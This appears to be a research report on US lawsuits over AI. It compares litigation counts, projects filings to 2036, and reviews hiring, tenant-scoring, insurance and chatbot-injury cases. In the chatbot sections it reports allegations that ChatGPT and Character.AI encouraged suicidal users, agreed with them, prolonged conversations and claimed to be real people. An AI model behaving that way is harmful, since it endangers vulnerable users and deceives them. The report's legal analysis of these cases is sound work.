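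The highest figure comes from a set of 168 cases in federal trial courts. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) credits the analysis to an April 2026 post on the legal site JD Supra and gives 22 cases for 2024 and 94 for 2025. OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of the 168, so a burst of suits against one company can greatly increase the total.

The middle figure comes from Testudo, which sells insurance against lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that US plaintiffs filed more than 700 such suits between 2020 and 2025, and that filings grew by 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. Those figures imply about 150 suits in 2024 and 350 in 2025.

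| Source | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.S. Held | AI disputes in US and foreign courts | 62 | 84 | 35% |
| Testudo | Generative AI suits in the US | About 150 | About 350 | 137% |
| AI Law Wiki | AI cases in federal district courts | 22 | 94 | 327% |

The AI Law Wiki percentage is high partly because it starts from only 22 cases. Testudo's data show a much larger increase in the number of suits, about 200 compared with 72.

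Differences in coverage explain only part of the gap. J.S. Held's total for all courts should be larger than a total for federal trial courts alone, yet it is ten suits smaller for 2025. Each compiler decides which suits are about AI and whether to count several complaints over the same event as one suit or many. Patent claims are the largest group in Testudo's data, at 11.9%, but Fattah, Qu and colleagues leave out suits over AI patents in *DAIL*, George Washington University's database of AI litigation, which includes suits over hiring, credit, criminal sentencing and accidents with self-driving cars. *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk*, by Armilla, another AI insurer, lists 189 matters since 2012, including some government enforcement actions that a forecast of private suits has to exclude.

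The choice of months can matter as much as the definition. In Testudo's data, generative AI suits rose 23% in the first three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but 81% in the first four months, according to Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025). If the 2024 suits were spread evenly over those four months, about three and a half times as many suits were filed in April 2025 as in April 2024.

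Figures also change as people repeat them. Risk & Insurance says generative AI suits grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, or about 81% a year. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) gives the same percentage but starts the count in 2012, which would mean growth of only about 20% a year.

Some of the growth in AI lawsuits has little to do with the harm AI causes. All federal civil suits rose by 17% in 2025, according to Law Street Media's *Year in Review*. Chatbots have also made it easier to sue without a lawyer. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) cites a paper in which suits filed without a lawyer made up 16.8% of federal filings in fiscal 2025, up from an average of 11%. Employment suits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro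 Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Judges generally don't let people without lawyers represent a class, so these suits add little to the number of group suits that could force a vendor to change its software.

### What the suits are about

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied federal court opinions, in which judges explain their rulings. In April 2026 they searched the government's online archive for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. They used GPT-5 to sort most of these into seven areas, and its labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 50.

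| Area of dispute | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 7% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3% |

Most opinions in the largest group concern people who used AI to write court filings, often badly. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reports a sevenfold increase during 2025 in cases where courts caught lawyers and litigants misusing generative AI. A count of opinions that mention AI will therefore rise quickly even if nobody sues over a job application that AI rejected. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* found 69 federal appeals court opinions since 2016 that mentioned AI, but AI mattered legally in only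 27 of them.

Few of the 559 opinions concern consequential AI uses. The two most relevant areas, justice and equity (which covers discrimination) and harmful conduct (which covers negligence and injury), contain 60 opinions, or 11%. Some of those 60 don't concern consequential uses either, such as a suit by video makers over YouTube's content moderation and one by a company that said others had used its AI service without paying. When the opinions are sorted by technology instead, only 39 involve systems that make predictions or decisions, such as a program that flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent.

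Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and abuses. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 147 incidents, or 15%, while discrimination accounts for 4% of the opinions, or 6% excluding those about AI in legal proceedings. System failures and safety problems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear equivalent among the seven areas. Intellectual property makes up a quarter of the opinions, but the closest category in the database has two incidents.

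They conclude that existing statutes affect what reaches federal court more than the location of the harm does. They mention the need to prove intent in discrimination cases as one barrier. This applies to constitutional claims against governments, but it explains less about hiring, where the Duke Power ruling let workers rely on unequal results instead of proving intent. Another likely barrier is that rejected applicants don't know software scored them. The comparison can't measure how much harm goes without a lawsuit, because the incident database includes only what people notice and report.

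Copyright suits attract more attention than their relevance to this forecast deserves. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), which the website keeps updating, counted 46 copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025, and a later map showed 81. Copyright suits are a minority of J.S. Held's database as a whole, although the firm's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) described copyright and content-creator claims in July 2026 as the majority of AI litigation. About 69% of the roughly 350 suits in the database up to the end of 2025 had nothing to do with intellectual property. Even if all 73 suits from the first half of 2026 had been about copyright, the share could not have passed 43%.

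Securities class actions, in which shareholders say that a company misled them, have even less to do with the use of AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 related to AI in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Of the 15, seven concerned AI development, five concerned data centres, and only three concerned a company's use of AI to improve its existing products. Most AI-related securities complaints challenge a company's risk disclosures or its explanation for disappointing results, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025).

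AI suits made up 13% of the main securities class actions in the first half of 2026 but 73% of the losses Cornerstone measures, or $385 billion on its narrower measure. These losses are falls in the companies' market value, and Cornerstone warns against treating them as a measure of liability or damages. A shareholder who wins such a case gets money because the company exaggerated its AI or hid a risk, and the company can go on using the same system, for example to screen applicants.

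The mix of suits may be changing. According to *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026), J.S. Held reported in October that disputes were shifting from how companies build AI systems to how the systems act once in use. J.S. Held (2026) lists five areas of growing scrutiny. Chatbot outputs, safeguards and automated decisions all bear on consequential use, while corporate disclosures and board oversight are mostly shareholders' concerns.

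### What the counts miss

Ruth Keller's dispute could easily be missing from these figures. If she sued in federal court, her suit should appear among the federal cases and perhaps in J.S. Held's database. It would appear in Yu and Hutson's study only if a judge wrote an opinion that used their search terms early on. The study would miss the case if the judge wrote "screening algorithm" throughout, a weakness that Yu and Hutson acknowledge. If Keller had to go to arbitration, a court might rule on the arbitration clause but not on the software. If the companies paid her after a letter from her lawyer, no court would have a record of the dispute.

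State court cases are a larger gap in the counts. Duane Morris counted 427 new suits under Illinois's biometric law in 2024. J.S. Held found 62 AI suits of every kind that year, even though its database includes biometric privacy cases. J.S. Held presumably missed most of the Illinois suits in its search or didn't count them as AI suits.

Trackers that rely on news reports and tips are also likely to miss ordinary people's cases. Suits over wrongful arrest and denied housing or jobs mostly involve one person and get far less press coverage, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching*. The George Washington University database depends partly on students and on suggestions from users. Some gaps are deliberate, as with Georgetown Law's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which is part of a tracker of health litigation and lists a single case, against the insurer Cigna.

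White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that a leading lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a death has settled in principle. The case still counts as a filing, but it will probably never produce a verdict.

Other disputes get counted more than once. One murder-suicide led to a suit against OpenAI in state court and another in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge let the federal one continue, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*. Both would count towards the 2031 question about deaths, because it counts complaints. Cornerstone avoids this in its combined totals by counting parallel state and federal suits once. Counting opinions inflates totals even more easily, since one suit can produce several over the years.

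### Projecting filings to 2036

J.S. Held's database has a figure for every quarter of 2026 so far, which makes it convenient for testing projections. In April, J.S. Held (2026) reported 31 suits in the first quarter and projected that the year's total would exceed 2025's 84 by nearly 50%, which is the result of multiplying 31 by four. After counting 42 more suits in the second quarter, the firm announced that 2026 was on pace to more than double 2025. But doubling the half-year total of 73 gives 146, which is only 1.7 times the 2025 total.

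The claim could come true only if filings kept accelerating. At the second quarter's growth rate of 35%, the year would end with about 207 suits. But the third quarter brought 42, the same as the second, for a total of 115, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). Another 42 in the fourth quarter would bring 2026 to 157, almost 1.9 times the 2025 total. More than doubling that total would take at least 54.

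Doubling a half-year count to project the full year can fail too. Shareholders filed 12 AI suits in the first half of 2025, and Cornerstone Research said in *Securities Class Action Filings Remain Steady While Size of Filings Increased Substantially* (2025) that such suits were on pace to far exceed the 2024 total of 15. Shareholders filed four more in the second half, for a total of 16, according to Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. Cornerstone has now doubled the 15 suits from the first half of 2026 to project 30 for the year.

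For a ten-year forecast, the shape of the growth curve matters more than any one quarter's count. Exponential growth means the same percentage increase every year. An S-shaped curve starts in almost the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, N/(K − N) grows by a constant factor each year, where N is the number of suits filed in a year and K is the ceiling. When N is small compared with K, N grows almost exponentially.

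The projections below all start from 157 suits in 2026 and use a growth rate of 56.5% a year, the five-year average that Ocean Tomo reports. The lower ceiling, 500 suits a year, is slightly above the peak for Illinois biometric suits. The higher ceiling, 5,000, is about a fifth of the 1997 peak for federal job discrimination suits.

| New suits | Exponential | Ceiling of 5,000 | Ceiling of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
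| 2027 | 246 | 241 | 209 |
| 2031 | 1,470 | 1,170 | 410 |
| 2036 | 13,800 | 3,700 | 490 |
| Total, 2027–31 | 3,650 | 3,140 | 1,560 |
| Total, 2027–36 | 37,900 | 16,500 | 3,900 |

Past data can't show which of the three curves is right, because all three come within 30 suits of J.S. Held's counts for 2024 and 2025 when extended backwards. The flat third quarter of 2026 is slight evidence of a slowdown, but a quarterly total of about 42 can vary by six or seven through chance alone.

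Earlier waves of lawsuits are better evidence against the exponential curve. Federal job discrimination suits grew by an average of about 18% a year between 1970 and 1989, less than a third of the rate assumed here. Many waves also shrink after their peak, which neither curve allows for. In Cornerstone's data, suits related to COVID-19 fell from 20 in 2022 to none in the first half of 2026, and cryptocurrency suits fell from 23 in 2022 to 9 in 2025. AI litigation will probably last longer than either of these because companies keep finding new uses for AI, but suits over any one use could decline in the same way.

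The choice of curve matters less for the question about ten required changes by 2036 than the ten-year totals suggest, because most suits that begin after 2031 will finish too late to count. Through 2031, the three curves give between 1,560 and 3,650 suits, so the highest count is a little over twice the lowest.

Only some of those would be group suits over automated decisions. Leaving aside AI in legal proceedings, 11% of the opinions Yu and Hutson studied involved systems that make predictions or decisions, and about a quarter of the opinions with individuals as plaintiffs came from class actions. Applying both shares leaves roughly 45 to 100 suits, far short of 290. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of opinions as shares of suits and assumes the mix stays the same.

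It also assumes that J.S. Held finds every suit. Testudo's data imply about four times as many suits for 2025, even though they cover only generative AI. If J.S. Held misses three out of four, the range becomes about 180 to 410, and ten required changes look possible.

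## Lawsuits over AI in hiring, housing, credit and health coverage

Private suits over automated decisions have forced few companies to change anything. Among the leading cases, only the one against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, has led to a settlement that requires a company to change its product. Mobley v. Workday, the case most like Ruth Keller's, has run for almost four years without a ruling on whether the software disfavours anyone.

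| Case and year filed | Decision at issue | Legal theory | Key ruling or outcome | Money for plaintiffs | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday, 2023 | Screening job applicants | Disparate impact, with the vendor as the employers' agent | Early approval of an age collective, 2025 | None | None |
| Eightfold AI, 2026 | Ranking job applicants | Credit-reporting law | None yet known | None known | None known |
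| Louis v. SafeRent, 2022 | Scoring tenants | Disparate impact in housing | Settlement, 2024 | $2.275 million | No scores for voucher holders for five years |
| Huskey v. State Farm, 2022 | Handling homeowners' claims | Disparate impact in housing | Main claim survived, 2023 | None known | None known |
| UnitedHealth and Humana, 2023 | Ending nursing-home coverage | Mainly breach of contract | Contract claims against UnitedHealth survived, 2025 | None known | None known |
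| Cigna, 2023 | Refusing medical claims | Breach of benefit-plan terms | Part of the case survived, 2025 | None known | None known |

### The vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform, and every employer has turned him down. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

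Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday says that it only supplies software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough to make Workday an agent, but she let him amend it. The amended complaint quoted a statement on Workday's website that the software could automatically move candidates forward or dispose of their applications.

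This time Lin accepted the theory, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Under the order, if an employer hands another company a function that employers traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, that company is an agent and is liable for its own discrimination. Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats software differently from a person reading CVs in an office.

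At the hearing, the judge had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

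Workday mainly argued that the word "agent" only makes employers answer for what their agents do, and that the appeals court for the western states had already refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin answered that the earlier ruling protected people with limited resources, and that this reasoning does not apply to Workday. But she rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because the company does not find workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now depends on disparate impact.

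The agent theory could still fail on the facts. Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's software takes part in hiring decisions and does more than apply employers' criteria. If the evidence shows that recruiters made the decisions and treated the scores as one input or ignored them, Workday may not have been the employers' agent.

A ruling in June 2026 gave plaintiffs a second way to sue the vendor. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Lin held that, under California's discrimination law, a vendor acting for employers is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are liable. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Many other AI developers are based in California, so they may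 face the same claim.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify them. Workday objected that customers use its features in different ways and that applicants differ in their qualifications. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that everyone in the group shared the central question of whether Workday's system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage.

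Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as refusing to recommend an applicant, and left open whether "fair" or "good" would count too. Two months later she added applicants scored by tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

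The ruling attracted attention mainly because it was, in the view of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the first preliminary certification in the country over alleged age discrimination by AI in hiring. The firm adds that judges grant such requests almost routinely.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Lin replied that a large number of possible victims was no reason not to notify them. In December 2025 she approved a plan to notify them. People who had applied through Workday at age 40 or older since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

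More than 15,000 people joined the age claim against Workday, or about one in 13,000 if 200 million were eligible. The low rate limits what Workday could owe on that claim, though the sum could still be large. A settlement would have to average about $6,700 per person who joined to reach the $100 million in the 2031 question.

The size of the case also strained the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed her criticism and said the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the lobby for older Americans, was in serious talks about joining them.

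### Whether the age law protects applicants

Workday's best chance of ending the age claim altogether is to argue that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants sue over unequal results. The relevant provision forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities. Two federal appeals courts, one covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and the other Alabama, Florida and Georgia, have read this to mean that only existing employees can bring such claims. In those states, a rejected applicant like Keller would have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate by age.

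Congress has considered bills to cover applicants but never passed one, which Workday argued confirmed the narrow reading. Workday also argued that a 2017 decision in favor of applicants by the same California court no longer stood, because the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin rejected both arguments in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). She wrote that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, and that she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive anyway.

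Workday asked to take the question to the appeals court immediately. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin refused in July because an early appeal would not end the case sooner while discovery was continuing. The delay helps the plaintiffs for now, but they could win at trial and then lose all 15,000 age claims on appeal. That risk should lower any settlement Workday offers. The claims over race and sex are safer because Title VII expressly mentions applicants.

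### The missing comparison

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must identify a specific practice and show that it causes significantly worse results for a protected group. In the Workday case, this means comparing how applicants of different ages or races fared when the software scored them. Both sides agree on the test, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts each customer owns its data, so she found that Workday lacked the control over it needed to be required to produce it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The plaintiffs can still ask employers for the records, but more than 11,500 organisations use the software.

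Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it. Other developers now have a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, and if they do, discovery will reveal less about AI than it did about cigarettes.

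In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that for the vast majority of the people who joined the collective there is no evidence that any feature scored them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

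Missing ages may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. Lin's 2025 order mentions a case against Google in which the judge told the two sides to work out how to use graduation dates to estimate applicants' ages. But this method requires records that contain those dates.

The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also takes this as a sign that the software made no difference, but most applications fail at any employer, so both groups would produce mostly rejections even if the software were biased. A fair test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at employers that used the features with the same gap at employers that didn't.

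The record in Mobley has a similar limit. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness for 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. At that rate of about one offer for every 13 applications, someone with average prospects would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. That is unlikely enough to raise suspicion, but applicants' prospects vary widely, and among so many people some will be rejected that often by chance.

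Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued and almost twice the median wait for a certification ruling. Her earlier rulings mostly favoured the plaintiffs, but in those she was assessing allegations, and she will now assess evidence. She could also keep only part of the group, such as applicants to employers that had a feature switched on. If she breaks up the group entirely, most of the 15,000 will probably drop their claims, because few could pay for an individual suit that costs as much as a year's salary.

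### Tenant scores

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays most of a low-income tenant's rent. The building's management company turned her down because of a low screening score from SafeRent. She offered references to show that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the score.

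Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent and the management company in May 2022. They alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, even though the voucher covered most of the rent. They also alleged that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge let the main housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed.

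The case against SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, including legal fees, and the settlement won final approval in November 2024, two and a half years after the case began. For five years, SafeRent may not show a score anywhere in the country for applicants who use housing vouchers unless an outside organisation has validated the score for fairness. SafeRent denied any violation and can still send landlords the applicants' records, so landlords may still reject some of the same people after reading the same credit history.

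Under the coding rule, this change counts as a result of private suits, and it should be the first of the ten in the 2036 question. The payment was below the typical employment class settlement, so its size alone cannot explain the change. SafeRent could meet the plaintiffs' demand by dropping one feature for one group of applicants. Workday would find it harder to meet its plaintiffs' demands because they challenge how its tools rank everyone.

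### Health coverage

Plaintiffs suing health insurers do not need a comparison group. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing home for rehabilitation. UnitedHealth stopped paying after less than three weeks, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued, alleging that the company had replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care.

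The plaintiffs' main surviving argument is that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its policy documents promised that clinical staff would decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaces them, but kept those for breach of contract and bad faith. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar suit over the same program.

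According to the UnitedHealth complaint, patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The error rate among all denials is probably lower than the 90% that many people cite, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Together, the figures imply that fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials are reversed. Appeals therefore pose little threat to UnitedHealth even if many of its denials are wrong, but a successful class action would change that.

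The suits against Cigna began in July 2023, after the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Plaintiffs say Cigna's plans promised a proper medical review. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna describes its system as simple software that matches diagnoses with approved treatments, so the coders for the 2036 count would have to decide whether it is AI.

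Government rules make it harder to attribute later changes to these suits. Since 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and regulators have told insurers that an algorithm alone cannot justify ending care. If UnitedHealth dropped nH Predict without a settlement, the coder would need a document showing whether it did so because of the suit or the rules.

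### Home insurance, loans and credit reports

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 after a long struggle over hail damage to her roof. Her lawyers lacked company data, so they used a survey of about 800 homeowners in the Midwest, in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white ones to have to submit extra paperwork. Huskey blames automated tools that flag claims for closer inspection. In September 2023 a judge let the main claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. The survey is useful evidence that State Farm treated Black and white customers differently, but it can't show whether software or staff caused the difference.

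In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to certify a class of mortgage applicants who accused Wells Fargo of using an automated underwriting system that disfavoured Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The clearest recent result over automated lending came from public enforcement. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to test its models for unfair results, after the state's attorney general alleged that its underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers.

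The suit against Eightfold AI, filed in California in January 2026, may be easier for other plaintiffs to copy. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected information about job applicants from unverified outside sources, without the applicants' knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. They argue that these rankings are consumer reports, like credit reports, so Eightfold must tell applicants about them and let applicants correct mistakes. Eightfold says it uses only data that applicants or its customers supply.

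If the plaintiffs are right, they don't have to prove that the rankings are biased. Like the Illinois biometric law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets fixed damages, which are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. Companies would probably respond much as Illinois employers did, keeping the rankings but adding a notice and a way to dispute errors.

### Finding out, and finding someone to blame

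Most of these plaintiffs learned about the software through an unusual event. Louis's building manager told her about the score. Reporters had written about the programs at UnitedHealth and Cigna before patients sued. Mobley inferred that software was involved because rejections arrived in the middle of the night. An applicant who is refused two weeks later has no such clue, so the suits come from a small and unrepresentative share of the people affected.

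When someone does find out, the vendor and its customer can each blame the other. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, while Louis's building manager said that it could not override the score. Workday says that employers reject applicants. Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan in 2025 after about 150 rejections, but he did not sue the company that made its screening software. Suing only one of them has drawbacks, since an employer may know little about how the scoring works and a vendor, as Workday has shown, may not have to produce the applicant records. Keller's decision to sue both would help her get the evidence, but she would have to pay to fight two sets of lawyers. The problem is smaller at UnitedHealth because it owned the company that developed nH Predict.

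The remaining suits have mainly cost the companies sued legal fees. Based on Chubb's estimates for other class actions, Workday has probably spent more on its defence than SafeRent paid to settle, and it still sells the tools it was sued over.

Governments are unlikely to fill the gap in hiring soon. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but it later deleted the guidance that the brief relied on, and the president has since ordered it to stop using disparate impact, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that even before that order, the agency had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI. The firm evidently doesn't count the iTutorGroup case, in which the software simply rejected applicants above a set age.

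## Lawsuits over AI that injures people

People injured by AI can show what it did more easily than rejected job applicants like Ruth Keller, who has to guess how a program scored her. A family that sues over a chatbot usually has the whole conversation, and a car's computer records what the driver and the software did before a crash. It is harder to prove that the AI caused the injury and that the developer is legally responsible. So far, injured people and their families have won confidential settlements over chatbots and a $243 million verdict against Tesla, but the leading cases have not produced a public order that changes a product for all its users.

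### Whether a chatbot is a product

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

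The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. The difference matters because a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, including the contents of violent video games.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in its design, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not check ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to block indecent content. What the characters said about sex and suicide was harder to treat as a defect, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design. The parents in the Snapchat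 case had relied on a similar distinction, which is less clear for a chatbot because the developer's design choices also shape what the chatbot writes.

Conway let the negligence claim continue because the company had released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control. She kept the deception claim because many characters insisted that they were real people. She also kept Google in the case, which matters because Google could pay a large judgment that a start-up might not be able to pay. Garcia alleged that Google had built the model underlying the app and supplied the computing power it ran on. In 2024 Google had also agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired its founders.

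All of this assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway only refused to drop the founders for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that the court had authority over them. Some supporters have overstated this result. *Litigation Case Study*, from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, says Conway pierced the corporate veil, which would make the founders answerable for the company's conduct.

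Garcia's suit settled in January 2026, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reports. The judge dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not public, so coders could not count any promise the companies may have made to change the app.

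The settlement also removed the best early chance for an appeals court to review Conway's reasoning. Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal when it lost, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech group that considers the ruling cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or may bring enough suits to overwhelm the AI industry.

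### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and given him instructions, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Other families and users also sued, and that November their lawyers asked California's courts to put eight suits before one judge.

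In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed to coordinate the product liability lawsuits over ChatGPT, which by then numbered twelve. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the plaintiff in a murder case opposed it. The Raines had the oldest suit and probably feared delay. The order paused all twelve cases, including OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over.

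As in the social media cases, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. But they all blame the same features: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, and tendencies to agree with users and prolong conversations. A verdict for one plaintiff would therefore raise the value of the other claims. The Lanier Law Firm, one of the firms behind the request, also represented K.G.M. at her trial against Meta and Google.

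Conway's ruling on products applied Florida law, so it does not bind California courts. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court in K.G.M.'s case did not extend product liability to social media and she won on negligence. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI could likewise win without persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a product, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

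Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two of the eight involve minors, so age checks and parental controls, the changes that companies have made most readily, would not have helped in the other six.

Some disputes remain outside the coordinated proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state suit concerns her murder, and a federal suit concerns his suicide. The judge in the federal case let it continue, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations. He did so partly because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle all the issues, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating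 the law, according to Courthouse News.

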